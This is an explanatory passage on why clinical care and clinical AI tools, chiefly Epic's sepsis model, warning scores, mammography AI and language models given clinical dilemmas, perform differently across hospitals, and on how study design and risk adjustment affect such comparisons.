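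The share of variation attributed to place also depends on which people are studied. Among Hungarians of working age without a job, place accounted for four-fifths of the variation in outpatient spending. Among people with above-median wages, it accounted for less than two-fifths, although both groups had the same public coverage. The American figure comes only from people over 65, so it may differ from the European figures partly because of age rather than the health system.

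The share of variation explained by place also differs between countries for the same type of care. Place explained almost none of the variation in Hungarian inpatient spending, but in the US, inpatient care was among the services where patients explained the least. A hospital group therefore can't use estimates from another country, or from another service in the same country, to determine how much of its own variation comes from its sites.

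### Diagnoses that appear after a move

Most comparisons between hospitals adjust for recorded illness rather than following people who move. This works only if equally ill patients receive the same diagnoses everywhere. Song, Skinner and colleagues tested this in *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices* (2010), using 51,914 Medicare patients who moved to a different region between 2001 and 2003. They divided regions into fifths by how much Medicare spent on patients in their last six months of life, a measure of how intensively local doctors practise.

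People from the least intensive fifth of regions had similar numbers of diagnoses before they moved, wherever they went. Over the following years, the number of major diagnoses rose by 62% among those who moved between regions in that fifth and by 101% among those who moved to a more intensive region. Laboratory tests and scans also increased faster in the second group.

Medicare's risk score predicts a person's spending from age, sex and recorded diagnoses. By the end of the study, people who had moved to the most intensive fifth had scores 19% higher than those who had moved to the least intensive. Song and colleagues calculated that adjusting for a difference that large would make death rates look 15% lower.

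The extra diagnoses may have been correct, since more tests find more disease and doctors in the less intensive regions may have been missing illness. But people who moved to more and less intensive regions had the same death rates a year later, which suggests that the two groups had been about equally ill. The main weakness is that the analysis of diagnoses left out everyone who died within three years, so it provides little evidence about the sickest patients.

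### How adjustment hides differences

In *Observational intensity bias associated with illness adjustment*, Wennberg, Staiger and colleagues (2013) used records of about 5.2 million Medicare patients to measure the effect on published comparisons. In the last six months of life, patients had an average of 10 doctor visits in the region with the fewest and 59 in the region with the most. Regions with more visits recorded more illness, but their death rates were no higher after adjustment for age, sex and race.

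The researchers then adjusted death rates with the Charlson index, a score that weights 19 conditions by how well they predict death. They also tried a corrected version, from which they had removed the part of the index that visit rates could predict. In Miami and Minneapolis, the choice of adjustment reversed the ranking:

| | Miami | Minneapolis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor visits in the last six months of life | 58.3 | 20.3 |
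| Deaths per 1,000, adjusted for age, sex and race | 51.6 | 43.4 |
| Also adjusted for recorded illness | 42.2 | 53.6 |
| Also adjusted for illness corrected for visits | 52.2 | 50.6 |

Miami's death rate was 19% higher than Minneapolis's before the illness adjustment and 21% lower after it. The same problem affects comparisons of spending. Medicare spent 32% more per person in the fifth of regions with the most visits than in the fifth with the fewest, but adjusting for Medicare's standard risk score shrank the gap to 8%. Someone who saw only the adjusted figures would conclude that the regions differed little in spending.

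Wennberg and colleagues use death rates to judge how ill a population is. If frequent visits kept sick people alive, two regions with equal death rates could have different amounts of illness, and some of Miami's extra diagnoses would reflect sicker patients. Evidence from movers makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because the same people gained diagnoses when they moved to another region.

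In *Adjusting Risk Adjustment*, Finkelstein, Gentzkow and colleagues (2017) estimated the size of the problem by applying the patient-and-place equation to measured health instead of use of care. They attributed half of the geographic variation in measured health to local diagnostic practice. Their correction lowered Miami's average risk score by 13% and raised that of St Paul, next to Minneapolis, by 10%. In Texas, patients in McAllen looked 25% sicker than those in El Paso before the correction and 15% sicker after it.

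The remaining half of the variation reflects real differences in illness, so ignoring diagnoses would also be a mistake. *Adjusting Risk Adjustment* reports that doctors tend to diagnose more intensively in regions where people really are sicker. A correction that removes everything related to visit rates, as Wennberg and colleagues' does, will therefore also remove some real illness.

Recording more diagnoses can hide a real difference in death rates between hospitals. For example, two hospitals might have equally ill patients, among whom 50 deaths per 1,000 would be normal. One orders more tests and records more diagnoses, which raises its expected deaths to 59 per 1,000, a distortion about as large as the one Song and colleagues calculated. If 58 of its patients per 1,000 die, it appears to do slightly better than expected, although that is eight more deaths per 1,000 than would be normal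 for patients this ill.

An audit of AI alerts can go wrong in the same way. A hospital that tests more will seem to have sicker patients, so a high alert rate caused by a faulty threshold will look like a reasonable response to illness. A 2016 study by Finkelstein and colleagues suggests that this error can be large. They attributed 22% to 37% of the gap between high-use and low-use regions to patients' health using corrected health measures, but would have attributed 40% to 80% using uncorrected ones.

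### Patients at two hospitals with the same AI system

The mover design also works when people change organisations without changing address. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* ranks private Medicare plans by how readily they record illness, using people who had switched into them from the traditional public scheme. It groups these people by the risk score the public scheme recorded the year before, which is a fair starting point because the new plan could not have influenced it.

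The studies above measured care, spending and diagnoses, not AI. To apply the design to a sepsis alert, a hospital group would identify patients who had attended two of its hospitals that run the same system. In the equation, *y* would record whether the alert flagged the patient, and *γ* would be the tendency of each hospital's instance to flag a given patient. Flags are better than raw scores because locally fine-tuned instances can need different thresholds, as those at Michigan and OHSU did.

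The estimated *γ* would include the hospital's testing habits as well as its software. Differences between patients explained only 9% of the regional difference in how many diagnostic tests Medicare patients received, so two hospitals may well give the same model very different data about the same person.

The number of patients need not be a serious obstacle. Suppose a quarter of patients change between flagged and not flagged from one hospital to the other. With 400 patients moving in each direction, the group could estimate the difference between the two instances to within about 3.5 percentage points.

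The harder problem is that hospitals transfer patients because their condition has changed. A person's yearly use of care is fairly stable, but the risk of sepsis can change within hours. Suppose that a small hospital and a specialist centre have identical instances. Among patients sent to the centre because they are deteriorating, the share flagged rises from 20% to 35%. Among those sent back as they recover, it falls from 25% to 12%. The equation would average the 15-point rise and the 13-point fall, and wrongly attribute all 14 points to the centre's instance. Using transfers in both directions doesn't help, because the two errors add up instead of cancelling.

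The group should therefore exclude transfers and use patients who changed hospital for reasons unrelated to their health that day, such as moving house or being taken by ambulance to a different emergency department because the nearest one was full. Even then, the comparison would show only that one instance flags the same kind of patient more often. To learn which instance is right, the group needs outcome labels, and these can depend on which tests and treatments each hospital orders.

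A comparison similar to Badinski and colleagues' physician study could use doctors who work shifts at both hospitals. If the same doctors act on most sepsis alerts at one hospital and dismiss most of them at the other, their personal habits probably don't explain the difference. The managers should then look at the workload, the number of false alarms and how the alert appears on screen before sending anyone for retraining.

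## The same AI system measured at several hospitals

Researchers usually study how clinical AI varies between hospitals by evaluating one product at several hospitals, each on its own patients, rather than by following patients or doctors who move. Comparing the results shows how large the differences are but is much weaker at explaining them, because the patients, data, settings and local fitting all differ between hospitals at once.

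### Four health systems and four fitted models

Wong and colleagues evaluated version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan, OHSU, six academic and community hospitals of Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, and MetroHealth in Cleveland. MetroHealth is a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. The study covered 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits that ended without admission, and used one definition of sepsis throughout.

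| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate before exclusions | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Share of sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Share of sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Median number of scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
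| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

Which hospital looks best depends on the measure. MetroHealth's instance had the highest AUROC, but OHSU and Emory had higher PPVs, mainly because sepsis was more common there. Michigan had the lowest AUROC and PPV, but its correct alerts came earliest, a median of 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, which are signs that they already suspected sepsis. Each hospital's median excludes the cases that the alert missed.

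Each site had its own locally fine-tuned model. The sites did not share patient records, so nobody ran Michigan's model on OHSU's patients. Michigan's low AUROC could therefore mean that its patients are harder to rank or that its model fits them poorly.

Version 1 ran in the background at all four sites and scored the same patients as version 2, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. The gap between the best and worst sites was 0.19 with version 1 and 0.10 with version 2. Local fine-tuning may have helped narrow the gap, but version 2 is also a different type of model with different inputs, so we cannot tell from this study how much each change contributed.

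Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston, tested version 2 without local fine-tuning. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 with each hospital stay counted once, and this is within the range of the four fine-tuned instances. Fine-tuning may still help, since Tufts's patients may have been easier to rank and its researchers chose which score to count for each patient somewhat differently.

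### One threshold for every hospital

A hospital group might want a single alert threshold because it would be simpler for staff who work at several sites. Epic recommends 25 for a first evaluation, according to the Tufts study. At 25, Michigan's instance would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, while the other three would catch more than 60% but with more false alarms.

A rough calculation suggests how large the differences would be. A threshold of zero catches every case, and the study gives the threshold *T* that catches 60%. Suppose that each extra point on the threshold loses the same share of the cases still caught. The sensitivity at a threshold *t* is then:

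$$\text{sensitivity}(t)=0.6^{\,t/T}$$

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity (*T*) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Estimated sensitivity at a threshold of 25 | 40% | 64% | 71% | 69% |

Michigan had 1,345 sepsis cases during its four months in the study, so with its threshold raised from 14 to 25, the system would miss about 270 more of them. This estimate assumes that scores fall off evenly. Real scores won't, so a hospital would need to count the true figure from its own stored scores. The direction of each change doesn't depend on the assumption.

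If a hospital group sets separate thresholds to give every hospital the same sensitivity, false alarms will create much more unnecessary work for staff at some hospitals than at others. When all four instances catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan's wrongly flags 17% of patients without sepsis and MetroHealth's only 4%.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compares two studies of the End-of-Life Care Index, an Epic tool that estimates a patient's risk of dying. Both studies used a threshold of 45. The tool flagged 63% of those who died among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford, but 23% among people aged 65 or over in the south-eastern US. Its specificity was 70% in the cancer patients and 98% in the older adults.

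### Explanations for the gap in AUROC

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that starts before a patient reaches hospital than sepsis that starts during a stay, which tends to be more complex. Most cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, while most at Michigan and OHSU began later. The researchers also point to the complicated cases that Michigan and OHSU treat.

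The researchers also suggest late blood counts as an explanation, but these fit the pattern less well. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC even though it lacked an early count for 20% of its sepsis cases, the second-highest share. Late counts matter more for the sensitivity figures, which leave out cases without an early count. If the alert caught none of those cases, Michigan's sensitivity among all its sepsis cases would be 42% instead of 60%, and Emory's would be 54%.

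Michigan's patients also stayed longer and received more scores, so a patient without sepsis had more chances to cross the threshold. This probably isn't the main reason for Michigan's low AUROC. When the researchers judged each score separately, by whether sepsis followed within four hours, Michigan's AUROC was 0.75 and MetroHealth's was 0.86, about as far apart as before. The gap between OHSU and MetroHealth shrank from 0.07 to 0.04.

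The mix of admitted patients and patients sent home may matter more. At Mass General Brigham, where nine hospitals shared one fitted instance, Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.92 among emergency patients who went home and 0.75 among those who were admitted. The overall AUROC was 0.89, because it is easy to rank a patient with sepsis above one with a minor injury. The median encounter lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, 22 hours at Michigan and 30 hours at OHSU.

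This mix alone could produce the whole range of AUROCs in the study. In an invented example, a model ranks a patient with sepsis above a mildly ill patient 95% of the time, and above a very ill patient without sepsis 75% of the time. At a hospital where 35% of the patients without sepsis are mildly ill, its AUROC is 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.82. Where 85% are mildly ill, it is 0.92. Hospitals should therefore report the AUROC for admitted patients separately before anyone attributes a low AUROC to the software.

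Four sites are too few to show which explanation is right. The median number of scores per patient ranks the sites in exactly the reverse order of their AUROCs, but this could be chance. Four sites can be ordered in 24 ways, and two of those match the AUROC ranking either forwards or backwards, so a factor unrelated to performance would match it one time in 12. Anyone who tries a dozen factors after seeing the results should expect to find a match.

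Dutta and colleagues' results suggest that the same fitted model can perform similarly at different hospitals. The AUROC was 0.88 at the academic hospitals, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the two critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural. Performance varied much more between units, and the AUROC on ordinary wards was 0.82, between the values for the emergency department and intensive care. The figure for each hospital type combines the hospitals of that type, so poor performance at one of them might not show. The hospitals also belong to one group and use the same record system, so the similarity can't be attributed to the shared model alone.

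### Version 1 and sicker patients

Version 1 used fixed weights, so local fitting can't explain why it performed differently between hospitals. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023) examined it at nine networked US hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. Patel and colleagues later obtained the figures for each hospital from the researchers:

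| Hospital | Sepsis rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

At hospitals A and B, the model was only slightly better than chance. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

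The correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is −0.80 across all nine hospitals (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), but only −0.21 without hospitals A and B. Hospital H had less sepsis than hospital E but an AUROC 0.10 lower, so something other than the sepsis rate must also affect the AUROC.

The sepsis rate doesn't affect the AUROC directly and is more likely a sign of how ill a hospital's other patients are. A hospital predicting how well a model will work there would learn more from the illnesses of its patients without sepsis.

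### What an I² of 99% means

Patel and colleagues combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. They pooled 11 results for version 1 of the sepsis model and found an average AUROC of 0.65, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from three sites. They also reported an I² of 99.7%, which is easy to misread as a measure of how much hospitals differ.

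I² is the share of the variation between results that chance can't explain. If *τ* is the standard deviation of hospitals' true AUROCs and *σ* is the typical error from measuring a limited number of patients, then approximately:

$$I^2=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\times100\%$$

An I² near 99% therefore means that the real differences are large compared with the measurement error. They may still be small in themselves, because a study with enough patients can measure each AUROC very precisely:

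| True spread (*τ*) | Measurement error (*σ*) | I² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 0.006 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 99% |

The last two rows have the same I², but the hospitals in the last row differ so little that few clinicians would notice. The hospitals in the top row differ as much as those in the middle row, but the studies were too small to measure the differences well.

The standard deviation of the AUROCs measures how much the hospitals differ, as the SCV does for surgery rates. For the 11 results on version 1 it is 0.063, and nearly all of that reflects real differences rather than chance because the studies were so large. If hospitals follow a bell curve around the average of 0.65, about 95% of them would have an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.78. Patel and colleagues' confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70 is much narrower because it describes the uncertainty in the average,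 not the likely range for a single hospital.

Even the wider range is only a rough guide to how much hospitals differ. Nine of the 11 results come from one hospital network, and the other two come from separate studies at the University of Michigan. Both Michigan studies used a threshold of 6, but one reported a PPV of 12% and the other 8%. Sepsis was more common in the first study (6.6% versus 4.9%), which probably explains part of the gap. Some of the spread in a meta-analysis therefore comes from the period studied and the researchers' methods rather than from differences between hospitals.

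The Deterioration Index, another Epic tool, predicts which ward patients will die or need intensive care. Its 15 results had a standard deviation of 0.056, so they varied about as much as the sepsis model's. Its I² was 97.2%, slightly lower than the sepsis model's. Some studies had only 400 to 600 patients, and their larger measurement errors lowered the I².

### Six warning scores at seven hospitals

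Seven of the results for the Deterioration Index come from Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024). *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* tested six warning scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays at the seven campuses of Yale New Haven Health, in the north-eastern US. Three of the scores used AI, and the other three were simple point systems, including the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which staff can add up by hand.

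All six scores had their highest AUROC at campus B. Five had their lowest at campus F, while the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) did slightly worse at campus D than at campus F.

| Score | Type | Campus B | Campus F | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.856 | 0.727 | 0.129 |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.881 | 0.746 | 0.135 |
| eCART | AI | 0.931 | 0.866 | 0.065 |
| NEWS | Points | 0.870 | 0.784 | 0.086 |
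| NEWS2 | Points | 0.874 | 0.780 | 0.094 |
| MEWS | Points | 0.806 | 0.736 | 0.070 |

A comparison with NEWS suggests that most of the Deterioration Index's weaker performance at campus F has causes outside Epic's software. NEWS is scored the same way everywhere and has nothing to fine-tune, yet its AUROC was also 0.086 lower at F, which is two-thirds of the gap for the Deterioration Index. The remaining third could come from the way the Deterioration Index works at F, or from its reliance on information that is less useful in F's patients.

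Patients at F were older than those at B, with a median age of 73 compared with 65, and more of them had kidney failure (26% compared with 15%). But this doesn't prove that the patients caused the gap shared by all six scores, because the scores also depended on each hospital's records and its decisions about intensive care. Campus F moved 5.5% of patients from a ward to intensive care and B moved 1.3%, while their death rates were much closer, at 3.0% and 2.1%. If F's doctors transferred patients who were less ill, those transfers would have been harder to predict with any of the scores.

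A hospital group can use this method with little extra work by calculating a simple score for the same patients its AI alert evaluates. It can then see whether a poor result at one site is specific to the AI.

### Sepsis Watch in four emergency departments

Sepsis Watch is a model that Duke University trained on its own hospital's records from 2014 and 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, which the researchers describe as little variation.

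PPV varied more. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* by Valan, Prakash and colleagues, set a threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases and found PPVs from 16% to 24%. The site with the highest AUROC, a stand-alone emergency department called ACH Green, had the lowest PPV. With thresholds set for a PPV of 20% at every site instead, sensitivity was 76% at the largest site and 27% at ACH Green. The alert was not equally useful across sites, even though the model ranked patients well at all of them.

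The AUROCs are higher than most of those for Epic's model, but the comparison is unfair. Valan and colleagues studied only the first 36 hours after patients arrived at an emergency department, when sepsis seems easier to predict, and used a different definition of sepsis. All four departments also belonged to one health system, so the study can't show how Sepsis Watch would perform in a hospital that records its data differently.

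### A software upgrade on mammography machines

Researchers could observe one part of a breast-screening programme in Grampian, Scotland, change while most of the rest stayed the same. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* describes a test of Mia, a commercial AI system that gives each set of breast X-rays a score from 0 to 1. A score at or above the threshold means the woman should be recalled for further tests. The researchers ran Mia on 55,916 past screenings from 2016 to 2019, so its decisions did not affect anyone's care.

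At the vendor's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service actually recalled 5.0%. Mia still ranked the images very well, with an AUROC of 0.95, so a hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed the excess recalls.

The vendor then used some of Grampian's data to calculate a local threshold of 0.2938. This revealed a sudden jump in recalls on four machines, on a different date for each. The machines were all the same make and model. Staff had upgraded the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8 at different times, but nobody had updated Mia. Monthly recall rates ranged from 8% to 13% on the old machine software and from 24% to 39% on the new.

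A change in the women screened is unlikely to be the cause, since it should have affected all the machines at once rather than on staggered dates. The first person to read each set of images also recalled women at similar rates, 4% to 7% each month before the upgrade and 3% to 8% after it. The new software had evidently altered the images in a way that affected Mia's scores but not human judgement. Few studies of AI in several hospitals can isolate a cause this well.

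The vendor responded with separate thresholds of 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. The researchers tested these on 45,444 screenings that the vendor had not used to set them:

| | Original threshold | Separate thresholds | First human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 48.3% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
| Share of 303 cancers found | 98.3% | 91.4% | 86.1% |
| Specificity | 52.1% | 87.6% | 95.2% |

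The new thresholds would have avoided about 16,000 recalls but missed 21 more of the cancers found at screening. Recalibration made Mia far more usable, but it still recalled more than twice as many women as the first reader. The researchers doubt that many screening centres have enough data or expertise to adjust thresholds on their own.

Other research on the same product found little difference between manufacturers' machines. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports that, on machines from three manufacturers at UK sites, Mia's specificity ranged from 89.2% to 89.9% and its sensitivity from 76.9% to 79.9%. Both studies can be right if results vary between machines from the same manufacturer. The vendor had already calibrated Mia on an older Hologic model than the one in Grampian, and the jump in recalls came from a software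 change within a single model. A hospital should therefore ask whether anyone has tested an AI system on the exact machine model and software version it uses.

Different machines can also shift an AI's scores without much change in how well it ranks cancers above other cases. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* found AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.92 for another mammography AI on two makes of machine. But at a shared threshold of 10, the system detected 90.1% of cancers on one make and 81.8% on the other. Setting a separate threshold for each make could fix most of this kind of problem.

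Setting a separate threshold for each type of machine can't fix an AI system's poor ranking of images. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine at six Swiss sites. The University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, *New Publication in Insights into Imaging* (2026), reports that a single threshold flagged 18.6% of the images, while separate thresholds flagged 12.7% and improved overall performance. Scores on one type of machine were unusually low even after the researchers adjusted for age and breast density, and performance remained poor with its own threshold. The researchers suggest that a system may need more training on images from such a machine. The study included only 130 cancers, so its estimates of how many the AI caught on each type of machine are less certain than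 its count of flagged images.

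## Tests that hold the cases fixed

When each hospital tests an AI system on its own patients, differences in results may come from the patients. Researchers can rule this out by giving every doctor, or every instance of the system, the same cases. Any remaining difference must come from the doctors, the software or chance. But researchers must then use paper cases or stored records, which leave out some of what staff at the bedside would know.

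### A thousand New York schoolchildren

An early experiment of this kind concerned tonsils. The American Child Health Association first reported it in *Physical defects* (1934), on a study of New York City schoolchildren that the association ran with the city's health and education departments. The experiment became well known through a 1945 article by Harry Bakwin, a New York paediatrician who, according to Time's *Doctor, Spare the Scalpel*, thought that doctors operated on far too many children.

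Of 1,000 children in the sample, 611 had already had their tonsils removed. Doctors examined the other 389 and recommended the operation for 174 of them. Different doctors, who did not know the earlier results, then examined the children whom the first doctors had passed, and a third group examined those whom the second had passed. The most complete counts are in Universität Hamburg's *"Ärztliche Kunst" oder Evidenz-basierte Entscheidungen*, which credits them to Bakwin:

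| Examination | Children examined | Recommended for tonsillectomy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 389 | 174 | 45% |
| Second | 215 | 99 | 46% |
| Third | 116 | 51 | 44% |

Only 65 children were left without a recommendation. If the doctors had agreed about who needed surgery, the second group would have recommended it for almost nobody. If every doctor had instead picked 45% of the children regardless of the state of their tonsils, the number left after three rounds would also have been 65 (389 × 0.55³).

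Doctors who weren't choosing at random could have produced the same table. They may have agreed about which tonsils looked worst, and each recommended surgery for the worst-looking half or so of the group in front of them. Their standard for surgery would then have dropped each time the group became healthier. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to send all 389 children to the second doctors, including the 174 already recommended for surgery. Doctors choosing at random would have picked a largely different set of children, while doctors with a relative standard would have picked the same ones.

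A sepsis model with a fixed threshold applies an absolute standard. If a hospital reran the model on the same data from the patients it had not flagged, the model would still flag none of them. But a manager who adjusted thresholds until every hospital flagged the same share of patients would bring back the problem of a relative standard, because hospitals with healthier patients would flag people who were less ill.

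Later accounts of the experiment give different figures. The blog Safer Healthcare Ireland (2011) quotes a version from Wennberg's book *Tracking Medicine* in which the second doctors recommended surgery for 40% of the children. That would leave about 72 children at the end, but the same passage gives 65. Van Munster and colleagues place the experiment in England, cite a 1958 publication, and write that one group of doctors selected 61% of the children and another group 94%. The 61% had already had the operation. Windfuhr (2016), in *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence*, writes that only 65 children had not had a tonsillectomy, when the actual number was 389.

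These errors matter because they mix past operations with the examiners' opinions. The examiners recommended surgery for 324 of the 389 children they saw, or 83%. The 94% figure is the share of all 1,000 children who had already had the operation or were recommended for it.

### Written cases

Written cases give every doctor the same facts. *Do physicians have a bias toward action?* (1991) used them to try to replicate the classic experiment with paediatricians. The decisions were whether to put drainage tubes in a child's eardrums, order an X-ray or send the child to an emergency room. One group of doctors rated how likely they were to act in each case. Other doctors then judged the cases where the first group had been least likely to act and those where it had been most likely.

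In the cases where the first group was least likely to act, the second group was more willing to insert ear tubes. It also tended to order more X-rays, though chance could more easily explain that result (p = 0.076).

Some increase would be likely even without bias. A case can get a low rating partly by luck, and a second opinion will then tend to be higher. The highest-rated cases should likewise tend to get lower ratings the second time, but the second group was no less likely to act on those. The researchers therefore concluded that the doctors seemed to have a bias toward action. The New York experiment could not have shown this, because nobody re-examined the children whom the first doctors had recommended for surgery.

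Researchers can also give the same written cases to doctors in high-spending and low-spending regions. If doctors in the high-spending regions choose more treatment for an identical patient, the difference can't be due to sicker patients.

However, doctors' answers on paper may differ from what they do at work. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2025), in *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*, list training, experience, colleagues' influence, financial incentives and lack of time among the influences on doctors' decisions. A written case tests the effects of training and experience but usually removes the time pressure and financial incentives. Two hospitals whose doctors give the same answers on paper could therefore still treat patients differently.

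### Four dilemmas and six language models

Researchers have put written cases to language models too, and can ask a model the same question repeatedly without it remembering its last answer. Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, put four dilemmas to six models, in five separate sessions each. They chose decisions on which guidelines give limited direction and doctors are known to differ:

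- whether to give blood to a patient with heart failure whose haemoglobin was just under the usual cut-off for transfusion
- whether to restart a blood thinner two days after doctors had sealed a bleeding ulcer
- whether to send home a patient who had recovered from pneumonia but whose kidney test had worsened slightly
- whether to "bridge" a patient, which means giving a short-acting blood thinner while the usual one is paused for a procedure

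The table shows in how many of the five sessions each model recommended the action:

| Model | Give blood | Restart blood thinner | Send home | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-o1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenEvidence | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

By these counts, two answers to the same question matched 75% of the time when they came from the same model and 53% of the time when they came from different models. Answers chosen by coin toss would match about 50% of the time.

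The 75% figure means that two hospitals running the same model with the same settings would get opposite recommendations about a quarter of the time if each asked it one of these questions once. An auditor who didn't repeat the question might look for a fault in one of the instances. The exact figure applies only to hard questions, short prompts and models from early 2025.

A model can also be consistent and wrong. In all five sessions, Gemini advised against sending the pneumonia patient home, but it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. OpenEvidence, a product trained on medical literature, never changed its recommendation on any of the four questions. Landon and colleagues warn that its short, confident answers can hide how uncertain such decisions are.

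### Sixty-seven aneurysm patients

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery. If one in the brain has not burst, doctors can monitor it, fill it with coils or clip it shut. For *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) summarized the cases of 67 patients whose treatment a hospital's specialist team had decided in 2025. They gave the same summaries to ChatGPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, five times each.

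They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 if answers match no more often than chance would produce and 1 if they always match. For the choice between monitoring, coiling and clipping, the results were:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | 0.75 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.62 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.61 |

The comparisons between models use each model's most frequent answer out of five, which removes much of the random variation. So single answers from two models would probably agree less often than the table shows.

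Claude also tended to favor monitoring more than the other two models did. In eight cases it disagreed with them about whether to treat at all, and in seven of those it recommended monitoring. This tendency resembles a surgeon's practice style, and a hospital that used only one of the models could not discover it by asking the same question again.

Each model gave the same answer all five times in more than 80% of cases. In the study by Landon and colleagues, this happened in only 12 of the 24 combinations of model and dilemma. The newer models may be more consistent, but the difference could also arise because the aneurysm summaries were more structured and the patients had not been chosen for being difficult.

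In ten cases, all three models recommended treatment but the hospital team chose monitoring. Narayan and colleagues checked the team's records and found that in all ten the team had relevant information that was missing from the summary given to the models. One patient had dementia, for example, and another had a stroke during the most recent procedure. The models' agreement was therefore poor evidence that treatment was right, because all three had received the same incomplete summary.

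Both studies compare products and repeated answers, not hospitals. A hospital group that uses one model everywhere would not see the differences between products. It might see differences caused by local prompts, but these studies can't show how large they would be, because the researchers gave every model the same prompt.

### One sepsis model under three definitions

Researchers can also hold the patients and the model fixed and change only the outcome label. Dutta and colleagues stored their sepsis model's scores without showing them to clinicians, so the scores could not influence treatment or the labels. They then compared the scores with three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is the usual choice in research. SEP-1 comes from US rules for reporting the quality of hospitals' sepsis care, and the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) is a public health definition for tracking how common sepsis is.

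| | ASE | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all encounters | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| AUROC, patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| AUROC, academic hospitals | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| AUROC, community hospitals | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis rate, academic hospitals | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Sepsis rate, community hospitals | 1.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

The AUROC varied by 0.09 between definitions, almost as much as the 0.10 between the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Those systems all used the same definition, so different definitions can't explain their results. But if one hospital used ASE and another used SEP-1, they could find a gap of that size between identical instances with identical patients. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the gap would be 0.15.

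Even when all hospitals use the same definition of sepsis, the choice of definition affects how they compare. The AUROC at community hospitals was 0.05 higher than at academic hospitals under ASE, but only 0.01 higher under SEP-1. Academic hospitals had twice as much sepsis as community hospitals under ASE and only slightly more under SEP-1, so adjusting for how common sepsis is would also give different results under the two definitions.

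The model's AUROC was highest under SEP-1, but its PPV was higher under Sepsis-3 at every threshold, at least partly because more than twice as many patients meet the Sepsis-3 definition. Hospitals that want to compare PPVs therefore can't choose a definition by its AUROC.

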